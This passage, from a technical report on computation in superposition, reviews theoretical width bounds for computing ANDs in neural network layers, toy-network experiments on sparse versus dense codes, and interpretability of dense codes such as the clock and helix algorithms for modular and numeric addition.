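*n*(*K* − 1)<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> neurons.

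The total number of features does not appear in this formula. With three features active at a time, the same 20,000 neurons could serve a million features, or 500 billion pairs, with the same average readings. The pair with the fewest neurons in common would probably still share about ten.

### Could a different layer manage without sparsity?

The example only shows that one construction fails on dense inputs. A short argument rules out large savings for any layer whose ANDs have to be readable as weighted sums of its neurons. Suppose all combinations of the 1,000 features are equally likely, and write each feature as *s* = 1 when present and *s* = −1 when absent. The AND of two features is then

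(1 + *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>)/4.

The products *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> for different pairs are uncorrelated, so they vary in 499,500 independent directions. Weighted sums of *M* neurons span at most *M* directions. If every reading must be within ε of the correct value, the sums must capture at least 1 − 16ε<sup>2</sup> of the variance of each product. So whatever the neurons compute, *M* must be at least (1 − 16ε<sup>2</sup>) times the number of pairs. For ε = 0.1, that is 84% of 499,500, or about 420,000 neurons.

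Putting a threshold after each sum allows larger errors. The case against dense inputs is then strong, but it depends on the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which says that no algorithm can find two on-off vectors in a list with no 1 in common much faster than by comparing every pair. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with observing that the conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute *T* ANDs, with no limit on the number of active features, using a number of neurons that grows more slowly than *T*/log *T*.

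### How wide does the layer have to be?

Hänni and colleagues count an AND as computed if some weighted sum of the neurons is within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. If each of the *N* input features has its own unit and the limit on active features is fixed, they prove that a width proportional to

(log *N*)<sup>8</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>

is enough when *N* is large. This grows more slowly than any power of *N*, but it is far from small. With logarithms in base 2 and a constant of one, (log *N*)<sup>8</sup> is 97 million for a thousand features, nearly two hundred times the number of pairs. For a million features it is about 25 billion, as Shi and colleagues also calculate. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but an error of 0.1 multiplies it by 100 and wipes out the saving.

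The worked example needed only 20,000 neurons, so the bound is loose. Part of the slack is visible in the proof sketch, where the largest error term for a layer of *M* neurons shrinks as (log *N*)<sup>2</sup>/√*M*. That would require a width of only (log *N*)<sup>4</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. The theorem is good evidence about how the required width grows, but little evidence about the size of an actual network.

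Layers inside a network usually receive inputs that are already in superposition. Each neuron reads its features from overlapping directions and picks up interference even from features that are absent. For this case, the paper's abstract gives a width of *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, but the theorem in the body gives √*N*/ε<sup>2</sup>, both ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, *N*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 and √*N* is 1,000.

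A rough estimate supports the larger exponent for this construction. Reading one feature from *M* dimensions gives an error of about 1/√*M*. Each neuron adds up roughly *N*/√*M* such readings, so if their errors have random signs, the total error is about √*N*/*M*<sup>3/4</sup>. This is small only if *M* is larger than *N*<sup>2/3</sup>.

No cleverer arrangement of the directions would remove the error of 1/√*M*. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a standard result about any linear readout that gives each feature its correct strength. The average squared interference between two features is at least

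(*N* − *M*)/(*M*(*N* − 1)),

which is close to 1/*M* when features far outnumber dimensions. For three arrows in a plane it is ¼, which matches the false reading of −½ in the earlier example. For 25,000 features in the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 layer, the typical interference is at least 0.036 per active feature. With random signs it grows as the square root of the number of active features, to 0.29 with 65 active and 0.50 with 200. By then an absent feature can easily look half present. Training doesn't seem to find a way around this: in 40 decoder matrices from trained models, Borobia and colleagues found 0.6% to 20% more squared interference than the minimum.

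In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the resources needed to store the inputs from those needed to compute with them. They give every AND its own threshold unit and ask how many dimensions the stored features need for the outputs to be right. With random feature directions and random inputs, *K* active features out of *N* need between 2 and 16 times *K* log *N* dimensions when *K* is very small compared with *N*. The multiple depends on how strictly one counts errors and whether one tunes the thresholds. For a million features, their formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions with 10 active and 21,000 to 29,000 with 100 active.

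The number of dimensions needed is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, but only because interference from random features partly cancels. If an adversary can choose the features whose directions interfere most, the number grows as *K*<sup>2</sup> log *N*. Li and colleagues also found that recovering the individual features before combining them can take fewer dimensions than reading the ANDs directly. When *N* = *K*<sup>4</sup>, recovering every feature with a threshold and then applying exact ANDs takes 18*K* log *K* dimensions, compared with 50*K* log *K* for the direct method.

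### Keeping errors from building up

Most interesting formulas have more than one step. A single layer can compute some of them, because any formula on on-off features equals a weighted sum of ANDs, and a neuron with a bias of −2 instead of −1 activates only when at least three of its input features are active, instead of two. But each level of two-input gates can double the number of features in an AND, to as many as 16 after four levels. With the connection probability still at 0.05, a layer needs 400,000 neurons to have 50 for each three-way AND, and 8 million to have 50 for each four-way AND. A deeper network avoids this growth, as long as its errors do not accumulate.

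The errors matter even when a threshold could still tell present from absent perfectly, because readings have to stay close to 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold while no ReLU layer makes their AND separable. In their example, some inputs are arbitrarily close to the boundary between present and absent. A ReLU layer can stretch small differences only by a limited factor, so it cannot turn these inputs into a clear yes or no.

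Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers between the AND layers to reduce the errors in the code. Each correction layer writes the approximate reading of each feature onto a random set of neurons, with weight +1 on some and −1 on others. Each neuron then rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase function made of several ReLUs. This removes any drift of less than a third, so a neuron that should be at 1 but has drifted to 1.2 returns to exactly 1. Averaging over the feature's neurons, with the signs taken into account, then gives a more accurate reading than before.

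Rounding fails if the interference at a neuron adds up to more than a third. It also fails if three or more active features share a neuron and push its total past 2, so the correction needs sparsity just as the ANDs do.

A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can imitate a logic circuit with *N* gates per layer, *K* of whose values are active at once, using a width of about *N*<sup>2/3</sup>*K*<sup>2</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs twice as many layers as the circuit and gives the correct output for all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. With a million gates per layer, the formula gives 90,000 neurons for three active values. For thirty, it gives 9 million, which is more than the million needed to give each gate its own neuron.

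The limit of *K* active values applies at every layer of the circuit. This makes NOT awkward, because the NOT of a rare feature is almost always true. The circuit has to avoid storing such values and instead use combinations like "A and not B", which is at least as rare as A.

These results also become useful only in very wide layers. Suppose a correction layer has 10,000 neurons and four features are active. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it should handle 10,000<sup>1.5</sup>, or a million, features. A typical reading would have an error of 0.02, and each neuron would add up readings of about 5,000 features, for a total error of about 1.4, which is far too much for the rounding to remove. With 10,000 features, the total error is about 0.14 and roughly 98% of the neurons round correctly, but then there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues add that the published argument for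 deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2, where small changes to an activation vector barely alter the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for an error-correcting mechanism. That seems right, because small changes could have little effect for other reasons.

### Storing answers and computing them

Universal-AND is a fixed task in which the layer always computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Adler and Shavit instead consider a network that has to compute a particular list of *T* ANDs in a particular order, with both its inputs and its outputs in superposition. The same architecture has to handle any such list, and its weights determine which list it computes.

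If few features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to log *T* is enough to represent which of the *T* outputs are true. Storing the function that computes these outputs takes much more space. *T* different ANDs can be listed in *T*! orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. For almost all of these orders, the weights must therefore hold at least log<sub>2</sub>(*T*!) bits, which is roughly *T* log *T*.

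For a million ANDs, this comes to 18.5 million bits. But if at most two inputs are active, at most one AND can be true, and identifying it takes only about 20 bits. The output can therefore be described far more briefly than the function that computes it.

At 8 bits per weight, 18.5 million bits fill a square layer about 1,500 neurons wide. More generally, a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision must be at least about √(*T* log *T*) neurons wide to compute *T* ANDs. The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network errs on a fixed fraction of a test set with one input for each AND, as long as that fraction is below half. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter and the list includes at most half of all possible pairs, the weights still need a number of bits proportional to *T*.

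The narrower layers that Hänni and colleagues construct for Universal-AND do not contradict this, because Universal-AND has no list of ANDs to specify. A short program could generate the wiring by drawing random connections with a fixed probability, so Universal-AND is easy to describe even though its neurons are polysemantic. By contrast, almost all ordered lists of a million ANDs have no description much shorter than 18.5 million bits, no matter how sparse the activity is.

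Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their lower bound. It needs about √*T* log *T* neurons and a constant number of layers, and it makes no errors if at most two inputs are active. Each AND is assigned a random set of neurons, called its output channel. The network routes both inputs of the AND to this set, where a bias of −1 keeps the neurons silent unless both are active. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each feature instead has its own set of neurons, and each AND is read from the neurons that two sets share.

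Output channels work well for features that take part in only a few ANDs, because a feature in many ANDs would send signals into too many channels at once. Adler and Shavit therefore take each feature that appears in more than *T*<sup>1/4</sup> ANDs (about 32 when *T* is a million) and instead give it a set of neurons that its ANDs share. Thresholds between the layers remove the remaining noise, so any number of these steps can follow one another.

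Their construction depends even more heavily on sparsity than the one by Hänni and colleagues. Allowing *K* active inputs multiplies the width by about *K*2<sup>*K*</sup> log *N*. Without the logarithm, the factor is 24 for three active inputs, about 10,000 for ten, and 32 billion for thirty. Nobody has shown that every construction needs this much width, so these figures apply only to this one.

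### What the theorems leave open

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Experiments on small networks have given mixed results. The network in *Compressed Computation* learned a dense circuit for Universal-AND. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reports sparse codes on a related task without ANDs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports patterns resembling output channels in networks trained on logical formulas.

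Being able to read an AND from a network does not show that the network uses it, because Hänni and colleagues prove that all pairwise ANDs can also be read from sufficiently wide random networks.

All of the constructions assume that features are either on or off. If features can vary in strength, the neuron ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1) outputs 1 when one feature has strength 2 and the other is off, just as it does when both have strength 1. The constructions also assume that features are sparse. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and suggest that networks may partly use compositional codes with dense features instead.

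## When small networks learn Boolean tasks, are their solutions sparse or dense?

Small networks learn both sparse and dense solutions. In the experiments below, the researchers knew the true features because they chose the task, and the networks were small enough for them to check a proposed explanation against the weights. In most of the experiments, few inputs were active at a time, but the weights ranged from fairly sparse to completely dense.

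### Codes in the signs of the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained a network to decide whether a formula was true. The formula joined eight ANDs, such as "*x*<sub>3</sub> AND *x*<sub>11</sub>", with ORs, and each of the 16 on-off inputs appeared in exactly one AND. The network had one layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output neuron. They trained it on 30,000 examples, each with two to six inputs on, using cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily.

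The weights look random until one puts the two inputs of each AND side by side and keeps only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In these neurons, the two inputs have almost identical weights. The neurons where both weights are positive form the AND's code. The code for *x*<sub>3</sub> AND *x*<sub>11</sub> is neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for *x*<sub>9</sub> AND *x*<sub>13</sub> is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Every neuron in a code computes roughly

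ReLU(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *b*),

where training sets *b*. This is the usual single-neuron AND, repeated on several neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit call the arrangement feature channel coding. It resembles the output channels in the construction by Adler and Shavit, except that gradient descent found it.

The codes overlap, which makes the neurons polysemantic. Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four ANDs, including *x*<sub>3</sub> AND *x*<sub>11</sub> and *x*<sub>0</sub> AND *x*<sub>4</sub>. It therefore also fires when *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> are on, although the formula doesn't pair them. The network still gets the right answer, because *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> share only neurons 0 and 4, while *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>11</sub> share six. *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> also both excite neuron 3, which has a negative weight to the output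 and so pushes it towards "false". The weights from *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>11</sub> to neuron 3 have opposite signs, so it fires much less when those two are on.

This network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have computed each AND with its own neuron. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit hypothesize that it shared neurons anyway because far more solutions have overlapping codes than separate ones, which makes gradient descent more likely to find an overlapping solution. Whatever the reason, polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that a network is short of neurons.

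The weights also reveal the formula. The researchers paired each input with the one whose weights, in absolute value, correlated most closely with its own. They tested this on networks of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. Whenever the network had enough training data to answer new examples well, the method recovered nearly all the pairs. This is good evidence that the network computes the formula in a way that matches its weights, which is what makes a computation logic-like. However, the method assumes that the formula consists of pairs, which an analyst of an unfamiliar network would not know.

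A second set of networks had 32 inputs and had to learn ORs of four-input ANDs. With 64 neurons and only four ANDs, each AND had on average 14 neurons that had positive weights from all four of its inputs and a positive weight to the output. Random signs would give about two. As the number of ANDs grew, the codes shrank. About half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those neurons were positive. With *j* neurons, *l* inputs and *k* ANDs, that leaves roughly *jl*/4 positive weights to build codes from. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so an AND gets about

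*jl*/(16*k*) neurons.

For 32 neurons, inputs and ANDs, this is 2, almost exactly the value in the trained networks. Errors appeared when the average fell below about 2, and the researchers found no sign of a fallback strategy.

At all three sizes tested (16, 32 and 64 neurons), errors began when there were about as many ANDs as neurons. According to the formula, this match results from using 32 inputs and is not a general rule. The formula doesn't give a strict limit, because several ANDs can share a weight. With 32 neurons, random signs already give each AND about one suitable neuron, however many ANDs there are.

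These networks therefore did not compute many more ANDs than they had neurons, and Adler, Alistarh and Shavit acknowledge that they did not really achieve superposition here. The solutions were not sparse either, although the computation is logic-like. Close to half of the first-layer weights were positive and most of the rest were negative, and the three codes listed for the 16-neuron network each use between a quarter and three-eighths of the layer.

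### A circuit in which every neuron helps with every AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on Universal-AND, the task of making the AND of every pair of inputs readable at once. His standard network had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Only three pairs are true at a time, so a network could score well by always outputting false. To prevent this, he weighted the squared errors so that pairs with neither input on, pairs with one on and pairs with both on counted equally as groups. He also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

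Each neuron's input weights settled close to two values. Typically, about three-quarters were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. No weight was close to zero, so every neuron responded to every input.

To see how an AND can come out of this, take two inputs, A and B, and sort the neurons by the signs of their weights from A and B. Suppose each neuron also adds a constant of 0.05, and ignore the other inputs for now. The four groups then have these activations:

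| A | B | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the columns for "both positive" and "both negative", subtract the other two, and multiply by four, we get 1 when A and B are both on and 0 otherwise. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the groups have about 562, 188, 188 and 62 members. The remaining active input adds noise to each neuron, but the readout removes much of this noise by averaging over all the neurons.

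This solution has dense activity as well as dense weights. When three inputs are active, every neuron with positive weights from all three fires, and these neurons alone make up 42% of the layer. In the worked example of the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues, three active features turned on 0.7% of the neurons. Yet two weights, a proportion and a small table are enough to explain the dense circuit.

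It is less clear that the hidden layer computes AND in particular, because different readout weights on the same four groups give any other function of A and B. For example, to get "exactly one of the two", one adds the two mixed groups, subtracts twice the "both negative" group, and multiplies by 20/3. Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Much of the computation may therefore be random mixing of the inputs, with AND chosen in the readout.

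Newgas also estimated when this circuit beats the sparse one. With *K* active inputs, *N* inputs in total and *M* neurons, the variance of its readings grows roughly as *K*<sup>2</sup>/*M*. For the sparse construction, he gets *K*/(√*M* log<sup>2</sup> *N*). Each neuron in the dense circuit is noisier, but every AND can draw on all of them. The dense circuit should therefore be more accurate as long as *K* grows more slowly than

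√*M*/log<sup>2</sup> *N*.

This comparison concerns growth rates, so it is weak evidence about the network he trained. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, with natural logarithms and a constant of one, the expression equals 1.5, which is less than the three inputs that were on. At that size, the "sparse" construction would also connect each neuron to 67% of the inputs. The trained networks are more convincing than the estimate, because they did not learn to give every pair its own neuron even when they had enough neurons to do so. In an earlier essay on the experiment, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas says he believes weight decay is responsible, because it encourages a network to spread a computation over many small weights.

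The dense circuit still needs sparse inputs. When about 10 or more of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, especially if the network had no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions output roughly 0.4(A + B) for each pair, so it added the inputs instead of computing AND.

### A dispute about a hundred ReLUs

The clearest evidence about what leads training to produce shared neurons comes from a non-Boolean task. Braun and colleagues (2025) gave a network 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. The network had to output the ReLU of each input with only 50 ReLU neurons.

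The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored input that is active causes an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network did better, which Braun and colleagues took as a sign that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network had a residual connection, which copies a layer's input directly into its output. It also stored the inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the copy of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues proved that training this network is equivalent to training a plain one, with no copy and no random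 directions, on the target

**y** = ReLU(**x**) + M**x**,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps. The network was therefore learning a linear mixture of its inputs as well as the ReLUs.

The messier target probably lowers the loss because the mixing makes some directions in the input space matter more than others. A network with 50 neurons can then handle the most important directions, and ignoring the rest adds less to the loss. Consistent with this, the neurons' weights in the trained networks lay mostly in the 50 directions that M makes most important.

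When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network trained with mixing also returned to the obvious strategy's loss as soon as they continued training it without mixing, so mixing did more than help training find a good solution. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the matrix entries grew, up to a size of about 0.03. These results are strong evidence that the original advantage came from mixing. They do not fully explain the network, since weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone beat the obvious strategy but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

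### Changing the loss

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) shares an author, Heimersheim, with the critique by Bhagat and colleagues. The researchers removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(**x**), with each input active 2% of the time. Under squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the others. When they replaced the square of each error with its fourth power, the network learned all 100 about equally well.

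They measured this evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the inputs' errors by the mean error. The ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8. The ratio barely changed across ten random starting points.

Suppose one solution makes an error of 1 on half the functions and none on the others, while another makes an error of 0.71 on all of them. Both have an average squared error of 0.5. The average fourth power of the error is 0.5 for the uneven solution and 0.25 for the even one, so the higher exponent favors spreading the error evenly.

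Linda and Phil show the same effect in a simpler setting in *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition*, with three features in two dimensions, one active at a time, and a linear readout. If the network stores two features perfectly and drops the third, the total squared error is 1 on a third of the inputs, or 1/3 on average. If it uses three arrows 120 degrees apart and scales each reading by 2/3, all three readings are off by 1/3 on every input. The total squared error is again 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the two solutions tie. With the fourth power of the error instead, dropping a feature still gives an average loss of 1/3, but the three arrows give only 3 × 1/81 = 1/27. Linda and Phil expect the tie under squared error to hold more generally, though they have not proved it.

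The effect of a loss depends on the rest of the network, so squared error does not always prevent sharing. Newgas used a version of squared error, and so did Elhage and colleagues in the small networks that learned superposition. Those networks applied a ReLU after the readout. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the error from the three arrows, so squared error favours the three arrows too.

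### What the hundred-ReLU network learned

Each input of the fourth-power network has large positive weights, around 0.34, to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call these neurons the input's codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords. The remaining 89% of the input weights are close to zero, averaging −0.02. To produce the outputs, the network approximately reverses the input weights, so it reads each function mainly from the neurons in its codeword.

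This solution is much sparser than the one for Universal-AND, although simply counting active neurons can hide this. A single positive input activates mainly the neurons in its codeword, while a single negative input should weakly activate most of the neurons outside it, because a negative input times a small negative weight is positive.

To test the codewords, the researchers took the activations that one input produced on its codeword and placed them on another input's codeword with the same number of neurons. For every such pair, the largest output was the second input's. The function the network outputs therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on the exact pattern of their strengths.

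They also tried to rebuild the network from the codewords and three numbers: one value for all the large weights, one for all the small weights, and a scale for the readout. For the readout, they used the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. They compared the rebuilt network's loss with that of the trained network and several alternatives.

| Network | Loss, as a multiple of the trained network's |
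|---|---|
| Three numbers and the trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers and evenly spread 5-neuron codewords, chosen to overlap little | 1.12 |
| Three numbers and random 5-neuron codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 functions exact, a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| 50 functions exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The baselines leave little doubt that the network shares its neurons usefully. The short description also captures most of what matters, since it gives a loss 13% above the trained network's. But a full description needs the 100 codewords as well as the three numbers. Listing the codewords takes about 2,300 bits, still far less than storing the network's 10,000 weights would take. An analyst needs this list to predict what happens when someone removes neuron 7 from this network, but can build an equally good network by generating new codewords with a simple rule.

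Some details remain unexplained. The large weights vary, and giving each one its own value lowers the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times the trained network's. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. When a single input is active, the outputs are also too small, at about 81% of the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because shrinking every output also shrinks the leaks into the many outputs that should be zero.

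In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) found a similar code in a small network trained on a different task, marking a few tokens as likely out of a vocabulary much larger than the layer's width. A Bloom filter stores a set in a list of on-off positions. Storing an item turns on the few positions assigned to it, and an item counts as present if all its positions are on. The trained network assigned each token a sparse set of neurons and seemed to work in much the same way, although Gibson does not yet have a complete explanation.

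### How far the results reach

These networks show that sparse inputs do not require sparse weights. Training on Universal-AND produced a circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output, while the network of a hundred ReLUs learned codewords of 5 to 7 neurons. Researchers have given short descriptions of both. Dense inputs can also lead to sparse weights. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the ReLU network on inputs that were active at least 20% of the time, it assigned one neuron to each of about half the inputs and largely ignored the rest. So frequent inputs can produce neurons that are easier to label than those produced by rare inputs.

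Only some of these comparisons isolate a cause. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the loss exponent and kept the task fixed, so the loss function was clearly responsible in their network. Universal-AND differs from the ReLU task in its outputs, ratio of neurons to inputs and use of weight decay, any of which might explain why its solution was denser.

All of the networks are also much simpler than a language model. They have one hidden layer, and in nearly all of these experiments each input had its own unit, so the network did not have to separate it from the others first. The researchers also knew which features to look for. Newgas expects weights with only two values to be rare outside toy models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a larger network, with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, and its errors were again evenly spread, but they did not check whether it used codewords.

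Adler, Alistarh and Shavit suggest that approximate Boolean logic may be central to many complex computations in neural networks, though they call this speculative. Their experiments provide little evidence for or against it, because nearly all of the tasks were Boolean formulas. Small networks trained on a different kind of task, modular arithmetic, learn a solution based on waves.

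## Can a dense code be interpreted?

Modular arithmetic works with remainders, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks that learn modular addition are the best-understood example of a dense code that can be described briefly.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early in training and, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, began to answer the other pairs correctly.

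### Adding on a clock face

The trained network represents each number as an angle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. These are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It combines them using the identities

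cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*.

The first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

Every possible answer *c* then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between *c* and this point. The right answer scores 1. With 113 numbers on one circle, however, its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network gets around this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are different distances apart. The score for *c* is a weighted sum of

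cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for the frequencies *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6.

This code is dense because none of the five cosines is zero for any of the 113 numbers, and the five sines are zero only for the number 0. A list of the active coordinates would therefore reveal almost nothing about the input, which is encoded in their values. Yet one short formula, with five frequencies and five weights, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores.

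The formula also predicts the effects of interventions. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. Deleting the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. The network's computation is describable by this report's standard.

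### Few frequencies, but always the same ones

A defender of sparsity could reply that the code is sparse in the Fourier basis, which represents any pattern over the 113 numbers as a sum of waves. The network makes significant use of only five of the 56 possible frequencies.

But this kind of sparsity differs from that of a sparse activation code, in which different inputs activate different small sets of units. If every wave had its own cosine unit and sine unit, the same 10 of the 112 units would be active on nearly every input. Deleting the other 102 would leave a fully dense code of ten units. The description is short because the code has few dimensions.

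Interpretation may not require a small number of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work on simple one-layer networks without attention found about *n*/2 frequencies for addition modulo *n*, which is all of them. If each frequency follows the same formula, a description of all of them is no longer than a list of five.

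The reply is stronger for individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the network, 433 get more than 85% of their variance from a single frequency. An analyst can therefore divide most of the layer into five groups and study them separately, which helps a great deal even though all five groups contribute to every answer.

Choosing the wrong waves can hide the structure completely. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication use all the frequencies about equally, and does not fully interpret the algorithm. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found a simpler description by reordering the numbers.

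Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 113, so multiplying two of these numbers is the same as adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup>, or 3<sup>5</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 17. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, the effective number of frequencies in the embedding fell from 52.7 to 4.1, and the number of neurons dominated by one frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512. At one of the four main frequencies, the wave alternates between 1 and −1, so that part of the wave calculation amounts to a logical operation that checks whether exactly one of the two exponents is odd.

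This evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations. Still, it is a good reason to think that a code may have a short description even when the usual basis doesn't reveal one. It also shows that interpreting a code can depend heavily on knowing the task.

### One code, two algorithms

We can understand a code without knowing how the network uses it. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59, and both learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. The first had ordinary attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, and it added angles as described above. The second had fixed attention and used a different method that starts by averaging the points for the two numbers being added.

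The average of the points for 10 and 3 on a clock face is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because all the averages that share an answer lie in a pair of opposite slices of the disc. ReLU neurons can carry it out more easily because it needs absolute values instead of products.

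The pizza algorithm makes errors when two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other on a circle. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. With only one of its circles, the second network answered 33% of sums correctly, and with three it answered 91%. The first network needed only three circles to answer every sum correctly. An analyst who had found the circles but not the algorithm could not have predicted this difference.

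*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network trained on pictures of the sums also uses trigonometric identities to combine waves.

### Numbers in language models

Some language models seem to add in a related way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activations for each number with a line and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spring,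 so they call the structure a generalised helix. It has nine coordinates, eight of which are nonzero for most numbers.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum. They then replaced the new number's activation with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation, and measured how much this raised the original answer's score. At the most responsive layer, the score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real original activation. An approximation using nine directions from principal component analysis raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

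The helix does not capture everything about numbers. Principal components did better on three of the five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, where they scored 6.65 and the helix scored 5.16.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the position where the answer will appear. The next blocks build a helix for the sum, and the last blocks turn it into a prediction. Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect, so a small circuit can operate on a dense code.

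The evidence for this algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who attribute arithmetic in language models to many rules of thumb, each implemented by particular neurons. The replacement tests also used only sums that GPT-J gets right, so they reveal little about the fifth of sums it gets wrong.

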